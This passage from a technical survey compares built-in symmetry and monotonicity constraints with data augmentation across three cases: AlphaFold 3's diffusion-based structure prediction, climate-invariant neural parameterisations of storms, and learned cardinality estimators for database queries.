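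Other rules were only soft constraints. Jumper and colleagues left the bonds between neighbouring residues unconstrained so that all parts of the chain could move at once. They penalised broken bonds late in training and repaired any that remained afterwards with a conventional physical model.

In CASP14, a blind test on newly solved structures, AlphaFold 2 had a median backbone error of 0.96 ångströms (Å), less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best method had a median error of 2.8 Å.

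### From noise to a structure

AlphaFold 3 also predicts how proteins bind to DNA, RNA, ions and ligands (small molecules such as drugs). Frames and side-chain angles designed for amino acids are awkward to extend to arbitrary molecules. Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, therefore replaced the structure module with a diffusion module, a network that removes noise from raw atom coordinates. A training step works as follows:

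1. The trunk processes the sequences and chemical formulas and produces a pair representation, much as before.
2. A program centres the true structure, then rotates and shifts it at random.
3. It adds random noise to the coordinates, sometimes a little and sometimes so much that the shape disappears.
4. A transformer receives the noisy coordinates as ordinary numbers, along with the trunk's output, and predicts the clean coordinates.
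5. The loss measures how far the prediction is from the true structure.

In the first phase of training, each step uses 48 noisy copies of each structure. The trunk runs once for all 48, so only the diffusion module has to be run repeatedly. The soft penalty on force models, by contrast, requires repeated runs of the whole network.

To predict a new structure, the program starts from pure noise and removes it in stages. Daigavane, Vani and colleagues (2025), in *Matching the Optimal Denoiser in Point Cloud Diffusion with (Improved) Rotational Alignment*, give a common form of the update, in which $D$ is the denoising network and the noise level falls from $\sigma_{i+1}$ to $\sigma_i$:

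$$y_i = y_{i+1} + \Big(1 - \frac{\sigma_i}{\sigma_{i+1}}\Big)\big(D(y_{i+1}, \sigma_{i+1}) - y_{i+1}\big)$$

If the noise level halves, the atoms move halfway towards the network's current prediction. The protein informatics blog Blopig explains in *Architectural highlights of AlphaFold3* that AlphaFold 3 also adds some fresh noise during this process. Early steps determine the overall arrangement of the atoms, and later steps determine the details of the bonds.

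Abramson and colleagues give several reasons for the new design. Removing most of the complexity of AlphaFold 2's structure module had reduced accuracy only modestly. Diffusion also gives sharp local geometry even when the network is uncertain where a part of the structure belongs, which made the penalties on bond geometry unnecessary. They also found that the network did not need built-in rotational or translational symmetry, and left it out for simplicity.

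### An improvement with several causes

PoseBusters is a benchmark of 428 protein–ligand structures. AlphaFold 3 placed 76% of the ligands within 2 Å of their true position, according to *How have AlphaFold 3's predictions been validated?*, part of a course from the European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI). *Performance and structural coverage of the latest, in-development AlphaFold model* (2023) reports 52.3% for Vina, a conventional docking program, even though Vina was given the experimentally solved structure of each protein. With structures predicted by an earlier AlphaFold, Vina's result fell to 13.1%.

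AlphaFold 3 also predicts single proteins and pairs of proteins more accurately than AlphaFold-Multimer 2.3, an extension of AlphaFold 2 to complexes. Abramson and colleagues report these gains mainly as P values ($1.7 \times 10^{-34}$ for single proteins), which show that the gains are unlikely to be due to chance but do not measure their size.

Comparing AlphaFold 2 with AlphaFold 3 does not isolate the effect of dropping equivariance, because other things changed too. The task grew from proteins to nearly all biological molecules, and the training structures ran to September 2021 instead of April 2018. A generative method replaced direct prediction, and the trunk also changed. The *Nature* paper on AlphaFold 3 does not compare the model with a version that has an equivariant diffusion module.

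AlphaFold 3 also keeps much of AlphaFold 2's architecture. Its trunk still updates the pair representation's entry for residues $i$ and $j$ using the entries that link each of them to a third residue $k$, because the three distances must form a triangle. The pair representation describes relations that do not depend on orientation, so only the diffusion module has to learn to handle rotation.

Later predictors do not settle the question. Chai-1, which largely follows AlphaFold 3's design, reports 77% on PoseBusters, so other developers can match the result without equivariance. Apple's SimpleFold also omits equivariance, while Genesis Molecular AI's Pearl reintroduces it in the diffusion module. But SimpleFold folds single proteins and Pearl predicts protein–ligand complexes, and their training data differ, so comparing them would not isolate the effect of equivariance either.

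### Why a denoiser can do without exact symmetry

A predicted force has to point the right way relative to the molecule that a simulation supplies, whereas a generated protein can face any direction. If the denoiser works slightly better in some orientations, sample quality will vary, but AlphaFold 3 normally generates 25 samples and keeps the one with the highest predicted confidence. Later diffusion steps can also correct earlier mistakes. Blopig describes a new random rotation at every step, which should stop errors tied to one direction from building up, much as random reorientation does in simulations of atoms. Nobody has measured how much each of these effects contributes.

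There is firmer theory about what augmentation teaches. Daigavane and colleagues considered a training set with one structure $x$, which appears in every orientation. Given a noisy input $y$, the prediction with the lowest expected squared error is an average over orientations $R$, weighted by how well each one explains $y$:

$$D^*(y) = \int w(R)\, R x \, dR, \qquad w(R) \propto \exp\Big(-\frac{\|y - Rx\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big)$$

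If $y$ rotates, the weights shift to the matching rotated orientations, so $D^*$ rotates too. The best denoiser is therefore exactly equivariant, whether the training set has one structure or many. As in the linear regression, full augmentation and constraint have the same ideal solution, although a real network only approaches it.

Even this ideal denoiser makes errors, because the same noisy input could have come from the structure in several orientations. Many orientations are plausible when the noise is heavy, and their average shrinks towards the centre, but one orientation dominates when the noise is light. Many diffusion models, including AlphaFold 3, avoid penalising the network for this ambiguity by rotating the true structure into the best fit before calculating the loss.

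Daigavane and colleagues showed that this alignment replaces the weighted average with the most likely orientation, which is accurate when $\sigma$ is small. They derived corrections proportional to $\sigma^2$ and $\sigma^4$ that take almost no extra computation. They tested these by training a small network on 50,000 snapshots of a chain of four amino acids. At low noise, the corrections made little difference, and the network did about as well without alignment. At the highest noise level, 10 Å, training with the second correction tended to diverge. The test covers only one small molecule, but it suggests that a denoiser can learn from rotated examples without careful handling of the loss.

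### Which symmetries a transformer learns easily

Rotation may also be an unusually easy symmetry for the kind of network in AlphaFold 3 to learn. Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, trained a small transformer to classify point clouds, using a limited number of transformed copies of each example. The transformer learned to ignore shifts, rotations and changes of scale from few copies. On a standard set of household objects, combinations such as rotation with shift were harder to learn. Stretches and shears, which change angles, needed many more copies and still gave lower accuracy on a set of artificial shapes whose labels stay correct under such distortion.

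Part of the explanation is the way attention compares points. For points $x_i$ and $x_j$ in $d$ dimensions, the score that determines their attention weight is

$$\frac{x_i^\top B\, x_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where training sets the matrix $B$. If $B$ is a multiple of the identity matrix, the score is proportional to the dot product, which rotation does not change. Training does not have to reach this exactly, since the weights depend only on differences between one point's scores. After training with 16 rotated copies per object, the transformer's attention weights hardly changed when Santos-Escriche and colleagues rotated new objects.

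The transformer also handled larger rotations than those in its training data, whereas Wang's ordinary networks, which predicted motion, failed at angles missing from their training data. The difference may be due to the architecture, but it may also be due to the task, because a classifier can tolerate changes in its internal values that would make a prediction of exact positions wrong. AlphaFold 3 has to output equivariant coordinates rather than an invariant label. Santos-Escriche and colleagues found that the same mechanisms can be building blocks for equivariance, but their networks had only two layers, and their results do not measure how well AlphaFold 3 learned equivariance.

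### Generating molecules with and without the constraint

Nowara, Rackers and colleagues (2025) made a more direct comparison in *Do we need equivariant models for molecule generation?* They compared VoxMol, the 3D image network whose symmetry error Shen and colleagues tracked during training, with E3NN, an equivariant version of it. Both learned to remove noise from images of drug-like molecules. To generate new molecules, the program adds noise to a known "seed" molecule, changes it over many small random steps, then removes the noise.

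The table gives the percentage of generated molecules that were chemically stable and the percentage that were unique. In each pair, the first figure is for seeds in a fixed orientation and the second is for seeds rotated by multiples of 90 degrees.

| Model | Parameters | Stable, fixed / turned | Unique, fixed / turned |
|---|---|---|---|
| E3NN, equivariant | 0.5 million | 41 / 41 | 95 / 95 |
| VoxMol, augmented | 111 million | 72 / 71 | 57 / 57 |
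| VoxMol, augmented | 28 million | 67 / 64 | 77 / 81 |
| VoxMol, augmented | 7 million | 53 / 49 | 90 / 92 |
| VoxMol, not augmented | 111 million | 66 / 61 | 75 / 83 |

The large augmented network behaved almost identically for fixed and rotated seeds. Smaller networks, and the large one without augmentation, showed differences of a few points, some of which may be due to chance. Rotations of 90 degrees are the easiest case for an image made of cubes, because they map the grid onto itself.

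The comparison of quality is less fair because VoxMol had about 200 times as many parameters as E3NN. A larger equivariant network would have taken too long to train. Even the small E3NN took 90 minutes for each pass through the data, compared with two hours for the full VoxMol. VoxMol produced more stable molecules but generated duplicates far more often. E3NN had the lower error on noise removal alone, despite being much smaller.

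VoxMol's internal features differed considerably between rotated versions of the same molecule, even when the outputs matched, while E3NN's were identical. Nowara and colleagues conclude that the augmented network learns parallel representations of the same object in different orientations, which may take up some of its extra parameters. An equivariant network can use that capacity for something else. For simple noise removal, however, training on 11,000 molecules, 1% of the full set, was enough to make VoxMol nearly equivariant.

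### Handedness errors and invented structure

Many molecules exist in left- and right-handed mirror-image forms, which can have different effects in the body. The distances between atoms are the same in both forms, so a loss based only on distances cannot distinguish them. AlphaFold 2's main loss aligns each predicted frame with its true frame and measures how far all the atoms are from their correct positions. This alignment can rotate a structure but not reflect it, so a structure with the wrong handedness has a high loss.

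AlphaFold 3 has no such frames. On PoseBusters, 4.4% of its predictions had handedness errors, even though the network receives reference structures with the correct handedness and the program marks down predictions that get it wrong. It also sometimes places atoms, or even whole chains, on top of one another. Giving up rotational equivariance does not fully explain the handedness errors, because a network can be equivariant to every rotation and still fail to distinguish mirror images. AlphaFold 2 did not predict ligands, so there is no earlier error rate for comparison. A variant of Boltz-1, a model based on AlphaFold 3's design, reduces both kinds of error by steering the atoms while it generates the structure, without a new architecture.

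Many proteins contain disordered regions, which have no fixed shape. AlphaFold 2 tends to predict long, loose ribbons for these regions, which biologists recognise as a sign of disorder. A diffusion model may instead invent plausible, compact shapes for them because its method is generative.

Abramson and colleagues addressed this by adding structures predicted by AlphaFold-Multimer to the training data. In these structures, disordered regions appear as extended loops, and AlphaFold 3 learned to produce similar loops. They compared versions trained with and without these examples on proteins from a disorder benchmark and report that the examples greatly reduced the invented structure. The remaining invented structure is rare and usually has very low confidence scores, according to EMBL-EBI's *What AlphaFold 3 struggles with*, though it can include convincing helices.

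AlphaFold 2 had used its own predictions in a similar way, to make up for the shortage of solved structures. Jumper and colleagues used a first network to predict the structures of about 356,000 proteins and kept the confident predictions. They then trained a new network from scratch, drawing 75% of its examples from these predictions and 25% from experiments, and accuracy improved considerably.

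Self-distillation in AlphaFold 2 and cross-distillation in AlphaFold 3 are both forms of data augmentation in which a model supplies the labels. Unlike a rotated copy of a correct structure, which is certain to be correct, a predicted structure may contain errors that the new network then learns. The extended loops that AlphaFold-Multimer predicts for disordered regions are a useful convention rather than true shapes. Training on them taught AlphaFold 3 to produce similar loops, but does not guarantee that it always will.

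### Proteins and ligands unlike the training set

Rotated copies and built-in equivariance do not give a model the information it needs to predict the structure of an unfamiliar protein bound to an unfamiliar drug, just as they could not give it the information to predict the energy of a new compound.

*Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, by Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), introduces Runs N' Poses, a benchmark of 2,600 protein–ligand structures released after the training data of four leading predictors. They found that the predictors largely memorise how ligands sit in proteins from their training data, which limits their use in designing new drugs. *Assessing the potential of deep learning for protein–ligand docking*, which introduces the PoseBench benchmark, reports that such models generally beat older docking methods but likewise struggle with new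 binding positions.

In an experiment described by EMBL-EBI, researchers altered the residues of a protein's binding site so that the usual ligand could no longer bind. AlphaFold 3 still put molecules such as ATP in their usual places, which suggests that it was recognising the protein rather than working out the forces between the atoms.

Results on FoldBench, which excludes targets similar to the training data, are more favourable. AlphaFold 3 succeeded on 64.9% of protein–ligand pairs overall, 69.0% of those with unfamiliar proteins and 64.3% of those with unfamiliar ligands. However, its accuracy fell as ligands became less similar to those in the training data, and grouping all unfamiliar ligands together may hide this decline.

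*Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* tested AlphaFold 3 on new ligands for a single enzyme. AlphaFold 3 put 92% of them in the right part of the binding site, compared with 80% for a conventional docking program, counting only whether the ligand's centre was within 2.5 Å of the right place. It could also reproduce the positions of ligands unlike those in its training data. Runs N' Poses covers far more proteins, so it is the better guide to performance when the protein is also unfamiliar.

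## Small-scale atmospheric processes in a warmer climate

A global climate model divides the atmosphere into columns about 100 kilometres wide and calculates how air, heat and moisture move between them. Storms and turbulence are too small for this grid, so the model estimates their combined effect with simplified formulas, which are a major source of uncertainty in projections. A neural network can replace these formulas after training on finer simulations that resolve storms.

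Climate change then causes a distribution shift, because a warmer planet has temperatures and humidities outside the network's training range. Warming is not a symmetry like those of the forces between atoms, so a program cannot transform a present-day atmospheric column into a warm one and determine how its storms would behave. Adding warm examples therefore requires new simulations. The alternative is to constrain the network using physical knowledge of how its inputs change with temperature.

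### A column of air as input

In *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning*, Beucler, Gentine and colleagues (2021) developed such a constraint. Their main network receives 64 numbers that describe one atmospheric column: temperature and specific humidity (the mass of water vapour per kilogram of air) at 30 heights, surface pressure, incoming sunlight and two flows of heat from the surface. It predicts the moistening, the total heating and the heating by two kinds of radiation at each height, for a total of 120 numbers.

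The training data came from a climate model that runs a small storm simulation inside every column. In the simplest version, ocean covers the whole planet. Beucler and colleagues ran this version with sea surface temperatures similar to today's, 4 degrees colder, and 4 degrees warmer. They trained networks on 47 million samples from the cold planet and tested them on the warm one, a gap of 8 degrees.

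### Three rescaled inputs

The constraint is one of restricted inputs, $f(x) = h(\phi(x))$, with a fixed formula as $\phi$. A good $\phi$ gives inputs whose distribution hardly changes between climates. Beucler and colleagues measured the change with the Hellinger distance between two probability densities $p$ and $q$:

$$H(p,q) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2}\int\Big(\sqrt{p(x)} - \sqrt{q(x)}\Big)^2 dx}$$

It is 0% if the densities are identical and 100% if they do not overlap.

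**Humidity.** Air can hold about 7% more water vapour for each degree of warming, so 4 degrees raise its capacity by $1.07^4 - 1 \approx 31\%$. Suppose that a layer of air can hold 20 grams of vapour per kilogram and contains 10. After 4 degrees of warming it can hold about 26 grams, and if it is still half full, it contains 13. The specific humidity has risen by 31%, perhaps beyond anything in the training data, but the relative humidity is still 50%. Over the full 8 degrees of the experiment, the capacity rises by about 72%. The first rescaling therefore replaces specific humidity $q$ with relative humidity:

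$$\text{RH} \approx \frac{R_v}{R_d}\,\frac{p\,q}{e_{\text{sat}}(T)}$$

Here $p$ is the air pressure, $e_{\text{sat}}(T)$ is the saturation vapour pressure at temperature $T$, and $R_v/R_d \approx 1.6$ is the ratio of the gas constants of water vapour and dry air. Subtracting the humidity from its maximum, instead of dividing by that maximum, does not work because the difference also grows with warming.

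**Temperature.** The second rescaling replaces the temperature at each height with the buoyancy of an imaginary parcel of air that has risen from the surface without mixing with its surroundings:

$$B = g\,\frac{h_{\text{parcel}} - h_{\text{sat}}}{\kappa\, c_p T}, \qquad \kappa = 1 + \frac{L^2 q_{\text{sat}}}{R_v c_p T^2}$$

In this formula, $h_{\text{parcel}}$ is the parcel's energy per kilogram, including the latent heat of its vapour, and $h_{\text{sat}}$ is the energy of saturated air at that height. $g$ is the strength of gravity, $c_p$ is the heat capacity of air, $L$ is the latent heat of vaporisation and $q_{\text{sat}}$ is the specific humidity at saturation. The factor $\kappa$ accounts for the part of the extra energy stored in vapour instead of raising the temperature. Buoyancy depends on the difference between the parcel and its surroundings, so it changes less than temperature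 when both become warmer. It also directly affects whether a storm develops.

**Evaporation.** The latent heat flux is the energy that evaporation carries away from the surface. It depends on the wind and on how far the air near the surface is from saturation, and the second factor grows with warming. Dividing by it leaves a quantity that mostly reflects the wind:

$$\frac{\text{latent heat flux}}{L\,(q_{\text{sat}} - q)}$$

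This works less well over land, where evaporation does not follow the same rule. The table gives the Hellinger distances between the cold and warm ocean planets.

| Input | Raw | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Humidity, about 4 km up | 35.1% | 8.2% |
| Temperature, about 1.5 km up | 64.3% | 14.7% |
| Temperature, about 14 km up | 33.5% | 42.2% |
| Latent heat flux | 14.5% | 9.9% |

Buoyancy made the match worse at 14 km but improved it in simulations with continents. A smaller distance also does not always mean better performance. Dividing the latent heat flux by the humidity near the surface gave a slightly smaller distance than the formula above, but the resulting network generalised less well. Beucler and colleagues therefore compared candidates by training in the cold climate and testing in the middle one, and kept the warmest climate for the final test.

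The first step of the rescaling removes no information, because temperature and relative humidity together determine specific humidity. Even after all three steps, a sufficiently flexible network could in principle infer the temperature from the buoyancy and relative humidity at the lowest level. The constraint therefore works mainly by keeping inputs within the range of the training data, which does not guarantee accurate predictions.

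### Errors on the warm planet

In the warm tropics, where surface temperatures exceeded the training range, the raw-input network's squared error was about ten times as large as in the cold tropics. The relative humidity rescaling alone reduced this error by a factor of 5 to 10. With all three rescalings, the error was within about 25% of the error of a raw-input network trained in the warm climate.

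The next table gives squared errors over the whole planet, in W²/m⁴, for models trained on the cold ocean planet. The last column shows errors under a different shift, to an equally cold planet with continents.

| Model | Cold ocean planet | Warm ocean planet | Cold planet with continents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, raw inputs | 288 | 759 | 242 |
| Network, raw inputs | 172 | 2,167 | 1,098 |
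| Network, rescaled inputs | 169 | 422 | 297 |
| Network, rescaled inputs and regularisation | 198 | 483 | 224 |

The raw-input network was much worse than linear regression on the warm planet, and further training on data from the cold climate increased its error there. Rescaling the inputs prevented most of this failure and added no parameters, since every network had 122,872.

Moving from an ocean planet to one with continents was a harder test, and the rescaled network still did worse than linear regression until Beucler and colleagues added two standard forms of regularisation, dropout (which randomly switches off parts of the network during training) and batch normalisation. In the opposite direction, rescaling alone raised the error from 247 to 312. The rescaling formulas compensate for a change in temperature, so there was no strong reason to expect them to help with a change in geography.

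### Simulating several climates

The data route is to simulate more than one climate and train on all of them. Most of the computing goes into the simulations. *Beyond the Training Data* (Heuer, Beucler and colleagues, 2025) describes global simulations that resolve storms as extremely computationally demanding. It uses ClimSim, a public dataset from a climate model that runs small storm simulations inside its columns. Ten simulated years take up 41.2 terabytes. Training takes little computing by comparison. In *Navigating the Noise*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained 2,970 networks of this general kind in about 2,290 GPU-hours, or about 46 minutes each.

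Rescaling still helps when the extra data are available. Beucler and colleagues trained networks on the cold and warm ocean planets together, with increasing amounts of data, and the rescaled networks had lower error in about 95% of comparisons. Their errors also depended less on which samples were in the training set. This is probably because rescaling makes cold and warm columns look alike, so the network can apply what it learns from one climate to the other.

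Which climates a network is trained on matters, as well as how many. Germain, Balogh and colleagues (2025), in *Improvement of a neural network convection scheme by including triggering*, trained one network on the present climate and another on a climate 4 degrees warmer, both with relative humidity as an input. The warm-trained network did well in both climates, while the other lost accuracy in the warmer one. A warm planet still has cool regions, and atmospheric columns outside its tropics provide information about today's tropics. Even so, on the ocean planet, a raw-input network trained in the warm climate had an error of 386 in the cold one, about twice that of a cold-trained network.

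*Multi-fidelity climate model parameterization for better generalization and extrapolation* (2023) supplements a limited amount of high-accuracy data with less computationally demanding, low-accuracy simulations that cover many conditions. It reports better predictions in an unseen warmer climate.

Another option is to use warm inputs without the matching outputs. In *CERA*, Liu and O'Gorman (2025) trained one network to compress columns from both climates into a few numbers per height, and a second to reconstruct the inputs from those numbers. A soft penalty made the distributions of the compressed numbers more similar between the two climates. A third network learned to predict the effects of storms from these numbers, using outputs from the cooler climate only. The table gives the average share of variance that each method explained.

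| Inputs | Training climate | 4 degrees warmer |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| Relative humidity and buoyancy | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| Learned by CERA | 0.75 | 0.53 |

CERA avoids the trial and error of finding formulas by hand, and a climate model can supply its warm-climate inputs without resolving storms. The hand-made formulas gave more consistent results when Liu and O'Gorman repeated the training with different random seeds, but they underestimated tropical rain in the warmer climate. In a second comparison that included heating by radiation, the two methods performed about equally well in the warmer climate.

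### A relation that may itself change

Rescaling works only if a given set of rescaled inputs has the same effect in both climates. Matching the distribution of each input separately does not ensure this, or that the inputs occur in familiar combinations. Liu and O'Gorman note that some processes have no climate-invariant form.

Beucler and colleagues' network predicts heating by radiation, but water vapour is the only greenhouse gas among its inputs. If the carbon dioxide concentration doubled, the correct outputs for the same 64 inputs would change, and no rescaling of the inputs could reveal the difference. The experiments did not test this because they warmed the planet by changing the sea surface temperature. In a recent review, *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate*, Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026) say that such models must, at a minimum, explicitly include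 greenhouse gases and other causes of climate change. They also conclude that learning the response to these causes from observations alone appears infeasible, since many of the relevant conditions have never occurred.

### Running inside a climate model

*Climate-Invariant Machine Learning* tested its networks only on stored inputs. In a coupled simulation, the network's output changes the state of the atmosphere, which becomes the network's next input. Small errors can build up until the inputs are unlike anything in the training data and the simulation crashes.

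In *Navigating the Noise*, Lin and colleagues coupled all 2,970 networks to a climate model in the climate of the original training data. Simulations lasted a full year in 42.7% of cases with relative humidity as an input, compared with 16.6% with specific humidity. Training on three climates, with relative humidity and the same total number of samples, raised the share to 70.0% and reduced the typical temperature error. Tests on stored inputs had shown no detectable benefit from the extra climates. Other changes that improved accuracy on stored inputs made coupled simulations less stable or less accurate.

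Generalising to a warmer climate is even harder. In *Stress-testing the coupled behavior of hybrid physics-machine learning climate simulations*, Lin, Bhouri and colleagues (2024) trained 330 networks for each of several designs and tested them in simulations 4 degrees warmer than the training climate. Only 4.5% of simulations lasted a year with specific humidity as an input, and 13% with relative humidity. Adding wind, ozone and the angle of the sun to the inputs raised the share to 23%. They concluded that such changes help but do not remove the need for training data from several climates.

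More recent systems are much more stable. Germain and colleagues replaced only the formula for deep convection (tall storm clouds) in a French climate model, and every simulation ran for the full five years, even in a climate 4 degrees warmer. They trained the network to imitate the existing formula, so the experiment tested how well the network transfers, not whether it improves on the formula. When the network used specific humidity, the rainfall error rose from 0.651 mm per day in the present climate to 0.976 in the warmer one. Using relative humidity instead lowered the error in the warmer climate to 0.845, removing about 40% of the increase. It also reduced the error in outgoing heat radiation from 4.98 to 3.72 W/m², but made estimates of reflected sunlight less accurate. Germain and colleagues warn that stability is not guaranteed if networks replace other parts of the model too.

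Heuer and colleagues moved a network trained on ClimSim into a different climate model, which is another kind of distribution shift. They added random noise to the inputs during training, a form of augmentation that requires no new simulations, and the coupled model then ran stably for at least 20 simulated years. The network also predicts its own error, so the climate model can rely more on the conventional formula when the predicted error is large.

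Building in conservation laws is also common. *Improved Precipitation Variability in the Community Atmosphere Model* (2026) reports stable 15-year simulations with a network whose architecture conserves energy and moisture. In *From stable online coupling to decade-long climate simulations*, Sarauer, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) achieved decade-long runs with a network for cloud processes, which they credit to physical constraints and repeated coupled testing. But conservation does not make a network accurate in a new climate. Beucler and colleagues cite an earlier network that obeyed conservation laws to within rounding error and still made large errors in a warmer climate.

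NeuralGCM, a model from Google, builds in more of the physics by calculating large-scale air movement with conventional equations and using a network for the remaining processes. Chen, Leung and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model*, ran a version trained on data from 2001 to 2018 with the sea surface up to 4 degrees warmer. Its global average changes in temperature and rainfall were similar to those of conventional climate models, whereas an earlier study had found that NeuralGCM departed from them at 4 degrees. Warming high in the atmosphere and the circulation of the stratosphere still differed. Chen and colleagues had no observations of such a climate, so they could judge NeuralGCM only against conventional models, whose own formulas for storms are uncertain.

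## Database queries unlike the training workload

Relaxing a condition in a database query can never reduce the number of matching rows. This rule is much less informative than the physical relations used to rescale a climate network's inputs, but it holds exactly, while they hold only approximately.

A query asks a database for the rows that meet certain conditions, often after joining several tables by matching a shared key such as a customer number. The database can carry out the same query in many ways, for example by joining the tables in a different order. A program called the query optimiser picks the plan it predicts will be fastest, based on estimates of how many rows each step will produce. Making these estimates is called cardinality estimation. If an estimate is far too low, the optimiser may choose a method suited to a handful of rows for a step that has to process millions.

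Zhao, He and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-aware Cardinality Estimation by Neural Network Gaussian Process*, distinguish two kinds of learned estimator. Data-driven estimators learn the distribution of the rows. They cope well with new queries, but training one on a single table of under 100 megabytes can take hundreds or thousands of seconds. Query-driven estimators learn from past queries and their row counts. They can train 100 to 1,000 times faster but become unreliable when users' queries change.

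Such shifts are common. Wu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Agnostic Cardinality Learning from Imperfect Workloads*, studied databases at ByteDance and found that in an average week, about 18% of a database's query templates had not appeared the week before. Queries with the same template use the same tables and the same form of conditions, and differ only in their values.

The usual measure of accuracy is the q-error, the factor by which an estimate $\hat c$ differs from the true count $c$:

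$$\text{q-error} = \max\left(\frac{\hat c}{c},\, \frac{c}{\hat c}\right)$$

If a query returns 1,000 rows, estimates of 100 and 10,000 both have a q-error of 10. A perfect estimate has a q-error of 1. A few huge errors can dominate an average, so researchers often report percentiles. A 95th percentile of 30 means that 95% of queries have a q-error of 30 or less.

### A wider range cannot return fewer rows

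Suppose a shop sells 1,050 products. Past queries show that 600 of them cost at most 100 euros, 900 at most 200 euros and 1,000 at most 300 euros. An estimator fits a quadratic curve to these counts, where $x$ is the price limit in hundreds of euros:

$$\hat c(x) = -100x^2 + 600x + 100$$

The curve passes through all three points, so its training error is zero. But it predicts 900 products for a limit of 400 euros and 600 for a limit of 500 euros. Both predictions are impossible because 1,000 products cost 300 euros or less. If the true count at 500 euros is 1,030, the q-error there is about 1.7.

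A monotone estimator that fits the same three counts must predict at least 1,000 products for 500 euros. If it also never exceeds the size of the table, its q-error there is at most 1.03. But for a limit of 50 euros, monotonicity allows any estimate from 0 to 600. If the true count is 300, an estimate of 1 is allowed and has a q-error of 300. Monotonicity therefore guarantees a consistent ordering, but it ensures accuracy only where the known counts on either side are close together. It also applies only to conditions, because joining another table can increase or reduce the number of rows.

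Some learned estimators violate monotonicity, the rule that narrowing a query's range should not raise its estimated count. *MonoM* (2025) describes a case in which narrowing the range lowered the true count but raised the estimate from a model called LW-XGB by 60.8%. *Are We Ready For Learned Cardinality Estimation?* (2020) reports violations in all three query-driven models tested, including LW-XGB and a neural network called MSCN. DeepDB, a data-driven estimator, obeyed the rule because it combines simple histograms using only addition and multiplication.

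### Blended, masked and narrowed queries

Augmentation is harder for database queries than for images or molecules. An image of a chair keeps its label when rotated, but narrowing a query usually changes its count, and finding the new count requires running the query. Without running it, we know only that the new count is no larger than the old one.

*CardOOD* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) compared six training methods with plain training. One of them, Query Mixup, averages both the numerical encodings and the counts of two queries. In the shop, averaging limits of 100 and 300 euros gives a limit of 200 euros, which would be labelled 800 instead of the true 900. The method strongly favours pairs with similar counts, which reduces such errors, but a blend of two different joins may not correspond to any real query. Query Masking hides random conditions during training and keeps the original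 count as the label. Fewer conditions should mean more rows, which probably explains why Li and colleagues found that this method risks underestimating.

Their own method, OrderEmb, uses the ordering directly. For each training query $q$, a program creates five narrower queries $q'$ by moving one end of a range inwards or removing values from a list of permitted ones. It does not need their counts. The network turns every query into an internal list of numbers $h(q)$, and a soft penalty encourages

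$$h_k(q') \le h_k(q) \quad \text{for every position } k$$

The penalty does not guarantee monotone estimates, because training may not reduce it to zero and the layers that turn $h(q)$ into a count are not constrained to be monotone. Creating 10 or 15 narrower queries instead of five slightly reduced accuracy, because training focused too much on the ordering.

The other three methods divide the training queries into groups, for example by number of joins. Deep CORAL and DANN train the network to represent all groups similarly, while Group DRO gives more weight to the group with the highest loss.

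The table shows 95th-percentile q-errors for MSCN, which processes a query's tables, joins and conditions as three separate sets. The first column covers queries with 7 to 10 conditions when 80% of the training queries had 2 to 6. The second covers queries with three or four joins when 80% of the training queries had at most two. The third covers query templates absent from training.

| Training method | More conditions | More joins | New templates | Training time |
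|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 28.5 | 82.1 | 88.5 | short |
| Query Masking | 26.5 | 79.8 | 48.2 | short |
| Query Mixup | 41.9 | 33.4 | 32.9 | medium |
| Group DRO | 30.3 | 78.2 | 51.8 | medium |
| DANN | 25.0 | 56.2 | 81.8 | medium |
| Deep CORAL | 25.1 | 50.3 | 37.9 | long |
| OrderEmb | 23.8 | 40.5 | 132.9 | long |

OrderEmb did best when the shift was in the number of conditions, which is what the ordering rule is about. On new templates, it had the lowest median q-error (1.05, against 1.60 for plain training) but the highest 95th percentile. Much of the difficulty came from one template with a date comparison of a kind not in the training data. The gains were often larger with a simpler network, whose 95th percentile on queries with more conditions fell from 127 to 32 with OrderEmb.

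Li and colleagues also gave the estimates to the database system PostgreSQL and timed the resulting plans. On the new templates, PostgreSQL's own estimates led to a total running time of 1,139 seconds. Plain training reduced this to 762 seconds and Deep CORAL to 722, so most of the saving came from replacing PostgreSQL's estimates with learned ones. With Query Mixup, the total was 838 seconds, even though it had the lowest 95th-percentile q-error. An error affects the running time only if it changes the plan, and q-error does not measure whether it does. For models trained on queries of one to three tables and tested on five-table queries, the best method reduced PostgreSQL's running time by 5.6% and plain training reduced it by 4.2%.

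### Monotone splines and separate models for each table

Wu and colleagues built the ordering into the architecture of their system, GRASP. They designed it for parts of ByteDance that share past queries and row counts but not the data.

For a single column, GRASP learns the cumulative distribution $F(x)$, the share of rows with a value of at most $x$. It then estimates that a table of $N$ rows has $N(F(b) - F(a))$ rows in the range from $a$ to $b$. If $F$ never falls, this estimate is never negative and widening the range never reduces it. The estimates for two neighbouring ranges always add up to the estimate for the combined range.

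GRASP represents $F$ as a spline, a curve made of short pieces that meet at points called knots. A network outputs the knots and slopes, but the design makes each knot higher than the one before and every slope positive. The curve therefore rises whatever the network's weights are.

For several columns, GRASP multiplies curves of this kind:

$$F(x_1, x_2) = P(X_1 \le x_1)\; P(X_2 \le x_2 \mid X_1 \le x_1)$$

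Here the guarantee breaks down. The share of rows with the first value between $a_1$ and $b_1$ and the second between $a_2$ and $b_2$ is

$$F(b_1,b_2) - F(a_1,b_2) - F(b_1,a_2) + F(a_1,a_2)$$

Suppose the four values, in that order, are 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2. They rise in both directions, as they should, but the result is −0.2, which would mean a negative number of rows. Wu and colleagues report that this problem affected only a small portion of queries.

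The splines still helped when the width of the ranges shifted. An earlier version of the model used an ordinary network for $F$ and was less accurate than MSCN with samples of the data. The new model matched MSCN without any data access, but it also combined the columns differently, so the improvement may not come from monotonicity alone.

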